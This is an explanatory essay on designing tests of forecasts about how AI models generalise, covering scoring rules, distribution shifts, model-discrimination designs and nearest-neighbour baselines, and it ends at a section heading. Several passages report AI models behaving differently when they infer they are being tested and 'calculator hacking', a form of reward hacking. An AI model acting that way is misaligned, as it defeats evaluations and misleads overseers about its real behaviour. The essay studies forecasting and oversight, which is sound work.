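# Choosing the distribution shift between initial and test evaluations when forecasts of AI generalisation are tested

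## What is a generalisation forecast, and how is it tested?

A generalisation forecast is a prediction of how an AI model will behave in conditions where it hasn't been tested, based on its behaviour in tests. Companies and regulators make such forecasts all the time, mostly without writing them down. For example, a company that tests a chatbot on two thousand questions and then releases it to millions of people is assuming that its answers to those questions are a fair guide to how it will answer others. If the company writes down its forecast before the outcome is known, others can score it and learn something about how well the company understands its model.

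The evidence for these forecasts comes from model evaluations, which give a model a set of questions or tasks and record what it does. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply in text to a request, or prompt. Some evaluations test for a capability, such as giving useful instructions for building a weapon, and others test for a tendency, such as rating job applicants differently by gender.

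Evaluation results can fail to hold in ordinary use for mundane reasons. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out that test suites cover too few of the uses people find for a model, and that test writers often pick prompts because they are likely to provoke failures, so the failure rate in the test differs from the rate in real traffic. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, it normally isn't feasible to test for all the rarest risks with standard evaluations.

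Even a good average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a weak guide to how a model will do on the next question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. Someone who knows only that figure cannot tell which AIME problems the model will solve, even if one is plainly easy and another plainly hard. The figure is also a poor predictor of the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

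### Chan's procedure

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research blog of GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Alan Chan proposed "prediction evaluation", a way to test how well people can bridge this gap. Chan dates the post to April 2024. An administrator gives a forecaster the results of some evaluations of a model, the initial evaluations. The forecaster can be a person, a team, a statistical model or another AI system. The administrator also prepares a separate set, the test evaluations, and the forecaster predicts their results without running them. Somebody then runs the test evaluations and scores the predictions.

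Chan argues that someone who cannot predict the results of a further batch of tests probably cannot predict behaviour in the real world either. That seems right. Success on the further batch is weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict real-world behaviour, because they can do well for reasons that have little to do with understanding. This is much of what makes prediction evaluations difficult to design.

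Chan works the idea through for an imaginary licensing regime, in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release certain high-risk models:

1. The developer submits a model with its evaluation results. From these the regulator builds test evaluations, for instance with a wider variety of inputs but the same category of task.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
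3. The regulator describes the test evaluations in detail.
4. For each one, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands over the predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

Chan treats a score near 50%, the chance level on yes/no questions, as evidence of poor understanding. With 40 test evaluations, random guessing would get 20 right on average and 26 or more right about 4% of the time, so 30 correct answers would be evidence of some understanding but 22 would not. After a poor result, the regulator could ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block release until the developer does better.

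The barrier in the second step matters most when the forecaster has something to gain, since the easy way to "predict" a test result is to run the test. Chan suggests limiting what the forecaster knows (a high-level description of the tests, or only some of them) and what the forecaster can do (less access to the model, less time, less computing power). Chan also warns against limits so strict that nobody could forecast the results of even a well-understood model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), AI forecasters worked under a strict limit, seeing only descriptions of benchmarks. They struggled to predict exact scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder.

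AI forecasters can also get the answers through temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed date of the forecast reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many forms of this leakage. Isolating a forecaster while it makes its forecast does not help if it read the results during its training.

OpenAI has run something close to a prediction evaluation on its own releases. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. AI graders estimated how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the team used those rates as its forecast for real use. The team froze the forecasts before inspecting the held-out measurements from real use, though the forecasts included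 a change that the team made to its pipeline after the model's release. The design is looser than Chan's because the forecaster may run the new model, though not on the conversations used to test the forecast.

Chan is not sure that prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer that doubts its results could run more evaluations instead of making predictions. Nearly everyone may also forecast badly, in which case testing individual developers would add little. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that skill at forecasting one sort of test carries over to the cases that matter most.

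### Scoring the predictions

Yes/no answers don't record how confident a forecaster is, so a forecaster who is 51% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. An administrator can ask for probabilities instead. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that a model will succeed at four test evaluations.

| Test evaluation | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success (1) | 0.01 |
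| B | 0.7 | failure (0) | 0.49 |
| C | 0.6 | success (1) | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | failure (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen success a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. This example has four pairs of a success and a failure (A and B, A and D, C and B, C and D). The forecaster ranks every pair correctly except C and B, where C got 0.6 and B got 0.7, so AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

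If the forecaster halves every probability, AUROC stays the same because the order hasn't changed, but the Brier score worsens to 0.231 because the probabilities are now too low. A regulator who wants to know which tests a model will fail cares mostly about the ranking, but needs accurate probabilities to estimate how many it will fail.

Plain accuracy, the share of yes/no predictions that come true, is easier to explain than either, but it misleads badly when most outcomes are the same. If a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 test evaluations, a forecaster who always answers "no" is 95% accurate but identifies none of the misbehaviour. Chan's 50% is therefore the right baseline for random guessing, but a forecaster who always gives the more common answer will be right as often as that answer occurs.

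In safety work, one outcome is often far more common than the other. The largest error in the OpenAI forecasts concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the developers intended). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Someone who predicted "no calculator hacking" for every conversation would still have been right 99.96% of the time, so scoring by accuracy would have hidden the error. Williams and colleagues instead measured the factor by which predicted and realised rates differed.

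The same thing happens when most outcomes are "yes". OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on 84.3% of the questions that Zhou and colleagues used, so always forecasting success would be 84.3% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.5. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, gives about 88% accuracy in predicting results on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version of the study, those two models succeeded on 71.3% and 68.3% of the questions. If the mix of questions was similar, always saying "yes" would have been about 70% accurate, so the method added just under 20 percentage points, compared with about 38 over a coin flip.

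The Brier score can also be misleading. In the example with 5 cases in 100, a forecaster who answers 0.05 every time gets 0.0475, which looks far better than the 0.175 above, without distinguishing between any of the cases. A Brier score is only meaningful when compared with the score of a constant forecast on the same cases.

### Five axes of shift

Chan does not specify how the administrator should choose the two sets, but suggests some ways to make them differ. The test evaluations could use more varied inputs. They could give the model different tools, such as web search, since users may add tools after release. Or they could set different tasks, for example by covering chemical weapons that the initial evaluations did not.

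The axis of shift is the feature that differs between the initial and test evaluations. Chan's suggestions yield three axes: wording, tools and new combinations of tasks, which are one way of setting a different task. Two more are model scale and the data used for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. On these two axes, the questions can stay the same while the model changes, which is the situation a developer faces with every new release.

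Take a coding assistant with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). In the initial evaluations it repairs single faults in short Python programs and, separately, translates short Python programs into JavaScript. The requests are in plain English and it has no tools. The administrator could then shift:

- Wording: the request describes the same fault in an irritable one-line complaint, or in French.
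- Tools: the assistant can now run the program and read the error message.
- Task combination: it has to repair the fault and translate the program in one go.
- Model scale: the same questions go to a model with 80 billion parameters, which the developer trained in the same way.
- Fine-tuning data: the developer trains the assistant further on a few thousand customer-service conversations and then asks the original questions again.

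A forecaster could approach any of these by surface similarity, looking for initial cases that visibly resemble the test case. The forecaster could also start from a mechanism hypothesis, a claim about what inside the model or its training produces the behaviour, specific enough to predict untried cases. For example, the assistant might repair faults by recalling common error patterns, without working out what the program does. If so, running the program should help it a great deal with unusual faults and hardly at all with common ones. A correct prediction supports the hypothesis only if surface similarity would not have led to the same prediction.

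### Why the choice matters

A test is least informative when there is no shift between the initial and test evaluations. If the administrator randomly splits one pool of results into the two sets, nearly every test case will closely resemble one the forecaster has already seen, so the forecaster can do well by copying the earlier results.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested how well models' scores could be predicted, using 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Each record gave a model's family, its size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. When the researchers split the records at random into training and test sets, a small neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in the test scores. But its training data often included the same model's scores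 on the same task with one and three worked examples, so it only had to fill in the score for two. When the researchers held out whole model families together with whole tasks, the figure fell to 86%. These are old models, and 86% is still high, but the drop is what one would expect.

The fall can be much steeper. Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of forecaster to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The first used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, so it relied on something close to surface similarity. The second was a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The third used only ratings of how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and of how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives each forecaster's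 average AUROC across the language models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| What the forecaster used | Random split | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

On the random split, the last two forecasters performed about equally well, and the first was a decent third. On new benchmarks, the embedding forecaster did slightly worse than chance on average. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.852 to 0.398, so it tended to rank the questions backwards. The ratings held up best. Because they describe the questions and not the inside of a model, this result is not yet evidence for a mechanism hypothesis. It does show that two forecasters can perform about equally on one test set and differently on another.

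A change between the initial and test evaluations is not enough to test a forecast if the results stay much the same. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a rule that copied the previous model's misbehaviour rates. The simulation was closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, largely because many rates had barely changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Copying is just as hard to beat when forecasting single training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better overall than repeating the last value seen, although both did on two of the sources.

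Any report of a forecaster's score should therefore include the score of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the result of the most similar initial case. It would also help, when choosing a shift, to know what caused the drop from 0.805 to 0.480 on new benchmarks. However, a new benchmark usually changes the subject, the wording and the answer format together, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

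## When does a shift force a forecaster to reason about mechanism?

A shift tests a forecaster's understanding of mechanism when it meets two conditions. First, mechanism hypotheses that fit the initial results must predict different results on the test evaluations, because otherwise a correct forecast can't support one hypothesis over another. Second, the actual test results must differ from what surface similarity would suggest, because otherwise the forecaster could succeed by copying the initial results.

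The administrator can write down what each hypothesis predicts and check whether the predictions disagree before running anything. Whether the test results will differ from the initial ones depends on the model, so the administrator has to do a trial run or guess.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives a toy case in which two hypotheses fit everything seen so far. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model picks a masculine word might be detecting doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men. However many sentences of the same kind a forecaster gets right, they cannot show which hypothesis is correct, but a sentence about a man with another job can.

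### Designs for telling models apart

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished research that aims to discover a mechanism from research that only aims to estimate a process's output over a range of inputs. Spreading observations over the inputs of interest makes sense for estimating output, but the useful observations for discovering a mechanism are the ones on which the candidate mechanisms disagree.

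*Robust Discrimination Designs* describes a simple rule of this kind, which William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed in 1965. The experimenter fits both models to the data so far, then takes the next observation at the input where the squared difference between their predictions is largest.

Box and Hill's procedure works for more than two models. As *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) explains, it gives each model a probability p and measures the experimenter's uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is highest when all the models are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The aim is to choose the observation with the largest expected reduction in entropy, but that reduction is hard to calculate, so Box and Hill maximise an upper bound on it instead.

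In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced T-optimality, a criterion that takes account of how far a rival model can bend. In the notation of Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, it treats one model, η0, as true. It then looks for the design ξ (the share of observations at each input x) that maximises

min over θ of Σ ξ(x) [η0(x) − η1(θ, x)]².

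The minimum is taken over the rival model η1's free parameters θ, so the rival is judged at its best fit. This matters for hypotheses about AI models, which people often state loosely enough to accommodate a surprising result afterwards. By this standard, a shift is useful only if the rival still fits badly after its supporters have adjusted it as well as they can.

The method's weakness is that it relies on assumed parameter values for the model treated as true. The best design can depend sensitively on these values, according to *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013). Atkinson and Fedorov proposed versions that address this by averaging over plausible values or guarding against the worst case.

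### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in the initial evaluations. All of these requests state a harmful aim openly, in words that often appear in such requests. The model might refuse because it recognises what the user intends or because it recognises the familiar words. Both hypotheses fit the initial results.

The administrator considers two shifts. One is to paraphrase the requests, but most paraphrases keep some of the familiar words, so the intent hypothesis predicts 95% refusal and the word hypothesis 93%. The other is to give the model tools, including one that opens files, and to spread the harmful task over several files in bland technical language. Here the intent hypothesis predicts 90% refusal and the word hypothesis 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

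The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly the results will tell the hypotheses apart. For yes/no outcomes, if the true hypothesis gives a probability p of refusal and the rival gives q, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the average amount by which each test item raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the results favour the true hypothesis over its rival. Meeter and colleagues divide the logarithm of the desired ratio by D to approximate the number of observations an experiment needs. For a ratio of 20:1, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3.00.

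If the intent hypothesis is true, the calculation for paraphrases is

D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.93) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.07) = 0.00339,

so the administrator needs about 3.00 / 0.00339 = 884 items. With tools it is

D = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.40) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.60) = 0.551,

and about 6 items are enough. In 884 paraphrases, the hypotheses predict about 840 and 822 refusals, a difference of only 18. With tools, each refusal multiplies the odds on the intent hypothesis by 2.25, so four refusals in a row already give more than 20:1. A single failure to refuse divides the odds by 6.

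Six items is an optimistic figure because it assumes that the items are independent, and fifty versions of the same request count as closer to one item than to fifty. The figure also depends on the refusal rates the hypotheses predict. If the word hypothesis predicted 80% refusal with tools, rather than 40%, the administrator would need about 82 items.

The approximation also gets worse when there are more than two hypotheses. Meeter and colleagues simulated a search for one coin that came up heads 45% of the time among others that came up heads 50% of the time. By the formula, reaching 99:1 evidence should take about 918 tosses. Their simulations took an average of 1,518 tosses with three coins and 6,060 with twelve, because much of the effort went into finding a likely candidate. Choosing tosses by their expected information still helped a lot, since picking coins at random took 24,206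 tosses with twelve coins. They also point out that an experiment good for rejecting one rival hypothesis may be poor for rejecting another.

The hypothesis that nothing has changed is always a rival. If the intent hypothesis is true, a forecaster who copies the old 95% is exactly right about the paraphrases and only five percentage points too high with tools. The expected Brier score with tools is then 0.0900 for the intent hypothesis, 0.0925 for copying and 0.34 for the word hypothesis. The tool test therefore separates the two mechanism hypotheses quickly, but it barely separates a forecaster who understands the mechanism from one who copies the old result.

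Harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, do much better on this point. Suppose the intent hypothesis predicts 10% refusal on these requests and the word hypothesis predicts 90%. Copying from the most similar initial cases gives 95%, since those cases contain the same words. The last two columns of the table show roughly how many items would give 20:1 evidence for the intent hypothesis if it is true.

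| Test items | Intent | Words | Copying | Items needed against words | Items needed against copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 95% | 93% | 95% | 884 | no number is enough |
| Harmful requests with tools | 90% | 40% | 95% | 6 | 146 |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 10% | 90% | 95% | 2 | 2 |

The test set needs cases where behaviour changes and cases where it persists. If it contained only harmless requests, a forecaster who expects every shift to reverse the old behaviour would do very well without understanding the mechanism. On an equal mix of tool items and harmless requests, a forecaster who always answers 95% and one who always answers 5% both have an expected Brier score of about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a forecaster who uses the intent hypothesis.

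### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues for a similar requirement on different grounds in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work. On her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. This means that the result agrees with the claim, and that the test would very likely have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

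Suppose the intent hypothesis passes if the model refuses at least 15 of 20 requests. On the paraphrases, it would pass 99.8% of the time even if the word hypothesis were true, so passing would be almost no evidence for the intent hypothesis. With tools, it would pass 98.9% of the time if the intent hypothesis were true and about 0.2% of the time if the word hypothesis were true.

A severe test must do more than be able to falsify a claim. Lee and colleagues, citing Karl Popper, want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test on paraphrases could falsify the intent hypothesis, since a refusal rate of 40% would refute it. But nobody who holds either hypothesis expects that rate, so the test puts the intent hypothesis at little risk.

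A claim can also be false in ways the administrator hasn't thought of. A model that refuses anything unusual would easily pass the tool test without recognising either intent or familiar words, though the harmless requests would reveal this. Because the tool test is severe against one rival explanation but weak against another, an administrator should say which rival explanations a test was meant to exclude.

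### Small models that fit the same data and follow different rules

The refusal example is invented, but Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested a real case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like (()), and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore label every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

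The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as `)(`. A model that counts brackets would label all of them true, and a model that checks nesting would label all of them false. The researchers defined accuracy by the nesting rule, so the first model would score 0% and the second 100%.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, but their accuracy on the test strings varied widely. Sixty-six scored exactly 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and only three followed the nesting rule on every string. Another 18 relied only on the first bracket, which gave an accuracy of about 55%. That shortcut would have failed on the familiar strings, so these models must have handled those in some other way. A forecaster choosing between counting and nesting would not have considered the right hypothesis for these 18 models.

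The models' initial scores were practically identical, so a forecaster who knew only those scores could not have predicted how each model would behave. Li and colleagues looked inside the models for a way to predict this. A transformer contains attention heads, components that assign a weight to each part of the input and draw more information from the parts with higher weights. In some models, a head's weights marked the positions where more brackets had closed than opened so far, which breaks the nesting rule. The researchers called these hierarchical heads and identified them using only the familiar strings.

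Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most test strings by the nesting rule. But about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

The researchers then predicted which unseen models would fall into the nesting group. With a random split of the models, predictions based on the presence of a hierarchical head had an AUROC of 0.85, and a forecaster trained on five simple statistics of the attention weights reached 0.88. But a forecaster that used only training settings (the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and weight decay, a penalty on large weights) reached 0.95. Models with the same settings tended to learn the same rule, so a forecaster could do well by matching each unseen model to similar models in its training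 data.

Forecasting by resemblance stopped working when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The settings forecaster fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the head rule and the attention statistics fell to 0.73 and 0.75. These figures are averages over only six of the nine combinations, because the other three did not contain both kinds of model. The result is still good evidence that looking inside a model can help when forecasting by resemblance fails.

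The second task was to turn English statements into yes/no questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results on a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "Does" but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't". All 79 models were perfect on the familiar sentences, and they differed essentially only in the randomness of training. Having an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary predicted that a model would apply the correct rule to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76.

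Li and colleagues tested whether these heads produce the behaviour they predict. They ablated the heads by forcing them to give every earlier position equal weight. In the bracket models, one type of hierarchical head seemed to support the nesting rule, because models that had it followed the rule less after ablation. Models with the other type followed the rule more after ablation, so those heads had been interfering with it. In the question models, ablation made almost no difference.

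The result for the obstructive heads appeared when the researchers classified heads by what they do on the test strings. When they used the familiar strings instead, which are all a forecaster would see, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of one type changed its pattern between the two sets of strings. Still, the results for the question models alone show that a feature can predict behaviour without being a cause of it that ablation can detect.

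Success on a well-chosen shift is evidence that the forecaster has identified which rule the model follows, but much weaker evidence that the forecaster knows how the model carries out the rule. Knowing the rule may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, but an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know its causes. The method relied on a large population of tiny models with two known rules. Li and colleagues expect it to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less and nobody has a list of the possible rules.

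### What behaviour alone leaves open

The bracket models show that models with identical initial scores can follow different rules. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that something similar can happen even when an observer has unlimited data. They assume that an AI acts to maximise a known measure of success according to an internal model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of the AI's decisions in the original environment. The observer sees decisions and outcomes but not the internal model.

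In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B here only as labels for the calculation.

Patients recover 40% of the time on treatment A and 60% on treatment B, and blood pressure also affects recovery. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two possible internal models of the AI fit everything the observer has seen, including the joint frequencies of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment. Under one model, these patients recover 20% of the time on A and 80% on B, so the AI picks B. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so it picks A. More observations from the original hospital would not help the observer tell which model the AI has.

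Bellot and colleagues also work out when behaviour narrows the possibilities. If the new condition was already common in the original environment, an observer can sometimes rule out a decision. Observations from several environments tighten the bounds further. But an observer who knows only that something about a variable will change, and not how, can't rule out any decision. This supports describing the test evaluations to the forecaster in detail, as Chan's procedure does. It also explains why some shifts call for a hypothesis about mechanism, because the initial results fit more than one answer and the forecaster can choose between them only by assuming something about how the system works internally.

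### What success across many shifts would prove

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under many shifts must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents which variables affect which others, so it can be used to predict the results of outside changes (interventions) as well as of passive observation.

Regret measures how far an agent's decisions fall short, on average, of the best available ones. If an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success from its decisions. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

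The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose decision A is better than decision B by a under one intervention and worse by b under another. If the first intervention has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p, the agent should be indifferent when pa = (1 − p)b, or p = b/(a + b). The value of p at which the agent switches gives the ratio of a to b. Enough of these switching points determine the probabilities in the causal model and the links between its variables.

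The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that at least some shifts would change it.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which set or transform a variable without reference to the others. These have to cover all the relevant variables, including ones the agent can't observe.
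- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to cope with unannounced shifts needs at least as much knowledge.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on these patients to learn what has changed. To keep assessing their risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

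A forecaster is also an agent in this sense. Its decision is the forecast, its success is measured by the score, and its environment includes the model under test. The first assumption holds, since a sealed forecast doesn't alter the model's answers, and Richens and Everitt list prediction among the tasks their theorem covers. The second resembles the requirement that a test set include cases where behaviour changes. If the best forecast is the same under every shift, good forecasts aren't evidence that the forecaster has causal knowledge.

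The analogy fails mostly at the third assumption. A prediction evaluation covers a handful of shifts, but the theorem requires success under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, including some inside the model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Some shifts also fit the framework poorly. Richens and Everitt note that changing the set of variables is not naturally an intervention, and adding a tool or moving to a larger model may change that set.

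The theorem shows only that the causal model can be recovered from the forecaster's answers across all the shifts. The forecaster may not be able to state the model or be conscious of using it. The model also doesn't have to describe neurons or attention heads. If the variables are the words in a request, the user's intent and the refusal, a forecaster could have an accurate causal model of all three without knowing anything about how the network computes them.

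Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under any known shift of this kind. So a forecaster who keeps failing despite a full description of the shift either lacks an accurate causal model or can't work out what it implies.

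## How can one check that similarity to known cases would not have been enough?

One can give the same test to a forecaster that can only copy the results of the most similar initial cases. If it scores as well as the developer did, then achieving that score didn't require understanding the model, though the developer may still understand it very well.

### The nearest-neighbour check

The check works as follows:

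1. Represent each case, meaning one model on one evaluation, as data. This could be an embedding of the whole prompt as a list of numbers, a set of labels for the task, language and tools, or facts about the model such as its developer and size.
2. Choose a distance. For embeddings, the usual choice is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For labels, count how many differ.
3. For each test case, find the k initial cases at the smallest distance.
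4. Average their results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With k = 1, this is plain copying.
5. Score these forecasts on the same cases and with the same measure as the forecaster's.
6. Compare the two scores overall and case by case, since a gap that comes from two or three cases may just be luck.

Here are six cases for the coding assistant from the start, with invented results. All of them ask it to repair a fault.

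| Case | Set | Type of fault | Program | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | initial | common | short | English | success |
| B | initial | unusual | short | English | failure |
| C | initial | common | long | French | success |
| D | initial | unusual | long | French | failure |
| E | test | common | short | French | success |
| F | test | unusual | long | English | failure |

Suppose the administrator represents each case by the program's length and the language of the request. E and F then each share exactly one label with every initial case, so all four initial cases are equally near and the baseline forecasts their average, 0.5, for both. Its Brier score is 0.25, no better than a coin flip. A developer who forecast 0.9 for E and 0.2 for F gets (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025 and seems to have shown insight.

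If the administrator instead judges similarity by type of fault, the nearest cases to E are A and C, both successes, and the nearest to F are B and D, both failures. Copying these outcomes now gets a perfect score of 0, so the developer has shown only that they noticed the assistant fails on unusual faults.

The administrator could have found the better representation without looking at the test results, by forecasting each initial case from the other three. When cases are compared by length and language, all four forecasts are wrong. For example, A's nearest neighbour is B, which had the opposite result. When cases are compared by type of fault, all four forecasts are right.

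A developer can beat both baselines on a different test case. Suppose F had been B's program again, but with permission to run the code, and the assistant had succeeded. The fault-type baseline would have given success a probability of 0, and the other baseline would have given it 0.5. A developer who gave it 0.8 would have had a squared error of 0.04, compared with 1 and 0.25 for the baselines.

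A baseline that copies the outcome of the most similar known case always forecasts 0 or 1, which can worsen its Brier score for a reason unrelated to similarity. If it is right 80% of the time, it scores 0.20. A forecaster who makes the same calls but says 0.8 and 0.2 gets a better score, 0.16, without knowing anything more about individual cases. Averaging over more neighbours, or moving the baseline's forecasts towards 0.5, makes the comparison fairer.

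The administrator can reasonably try several representations but should list them in advance. If twenty baselines give independent random answers to 20 yes/no items, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets 14 or more right. Someone who picks the best baseline afterwards will therefore sometimes conclude that similarity was enough when it wasn't.

Whoever thought of sorting the cases by type of fault may have done so because they already suspected how the assistant works. If the only representation that succeeds was built around the developer's hypothesis, its success doesn't show that surface similarity was enough. I don't know of a clean rule for this, but it helps to have someone who hasn't heard the hypothesis write the labels.

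### A poor distance can make a test look harder than it is

Drug discovery has a well-studied version of this check, where the task is to predict whether a molecule will be active against a biological target from molecules that chemists have already tested. *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2017) compares the nearest-neighbour rule (k = 1) with a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, on 560 targets from one benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC for three ways of describing a molecule.

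| Description of the molecule | Nearest neighbour | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed fingerprint (ECFP4) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| A different standard fingerprint (MACCS) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Little more than counts of atoms | 0.57 | 0.78 |

With atom counts alone, copying is only slightly better than chance, but the random forest still reaches 0.78, even though the counts contain no information about the molecule's shape. Wallach and Heifets suspect that weaknesses in the benchmark explain this result. So when copying fails, an administrator should try a better distance and a standard learning method on the same surface features before concluding that the test needs a mechanism hypothesis.

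More elaborate descriptions are not always better, though. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) tested methods for predicting the properties of materials and found that building in domain knowledge didn't improve predictions on most tasks.

Wallach and Heifets also propose a measure of how far a data set lends itself to copying. In the terms of a prediction evaluation, let S and F be the initial successes and failures, and S′ and F′ the test successes and failures. For two sets V and T, H(V, T) is the share of cases in V that have a neighbour in T within some distance, averaged over distances from 0 to 1. The bias is then

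B = [H(S′, S) − H(S′, F)] + [H(F′, F) − H(F′, S)].

The first bracket is positive if test successes lie closer to initial successes than to initial failures, and the second is positive if test failures lie closer to initial failures than to initial successes. Across the 560 targets, the correlation between B and the random forest's AUROC was 0.84. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on new kinds of molecule. The correlation doesn't prove that the forest was merely memorising, since similar molecules often behave alike.

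Making the test cases less similar to the initial ones doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. In one illustration, the four H terms are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so B = (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. If every term falls by 0.3, B is still 0.8. The test cases now look quite unlike the initial ones, but each is still more similar to initial cases with the same result than to those with a different result, so copying the result of similar cases still works. An administrator who measures only how different the new prompts are would miss the remaining bias.

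Both brackets matter. Another benchmark, MUV, was designed so that its active molecules did not clump together. On its 17 targets, the bracket for active molecules was negative, as intended, but the bracket for inactive ones was about 0.4, so a method could still do well by recognising the inactive molecules. A safety test could have the same flaw if its designers carefully vary the harmful requests but take all the harmless ones from a single source.

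The drawback is that B depends on the test results. The administrator can calculate it after the test, or beforehand from a trial run, but not from the prompts alone.

### Holding out whole groups

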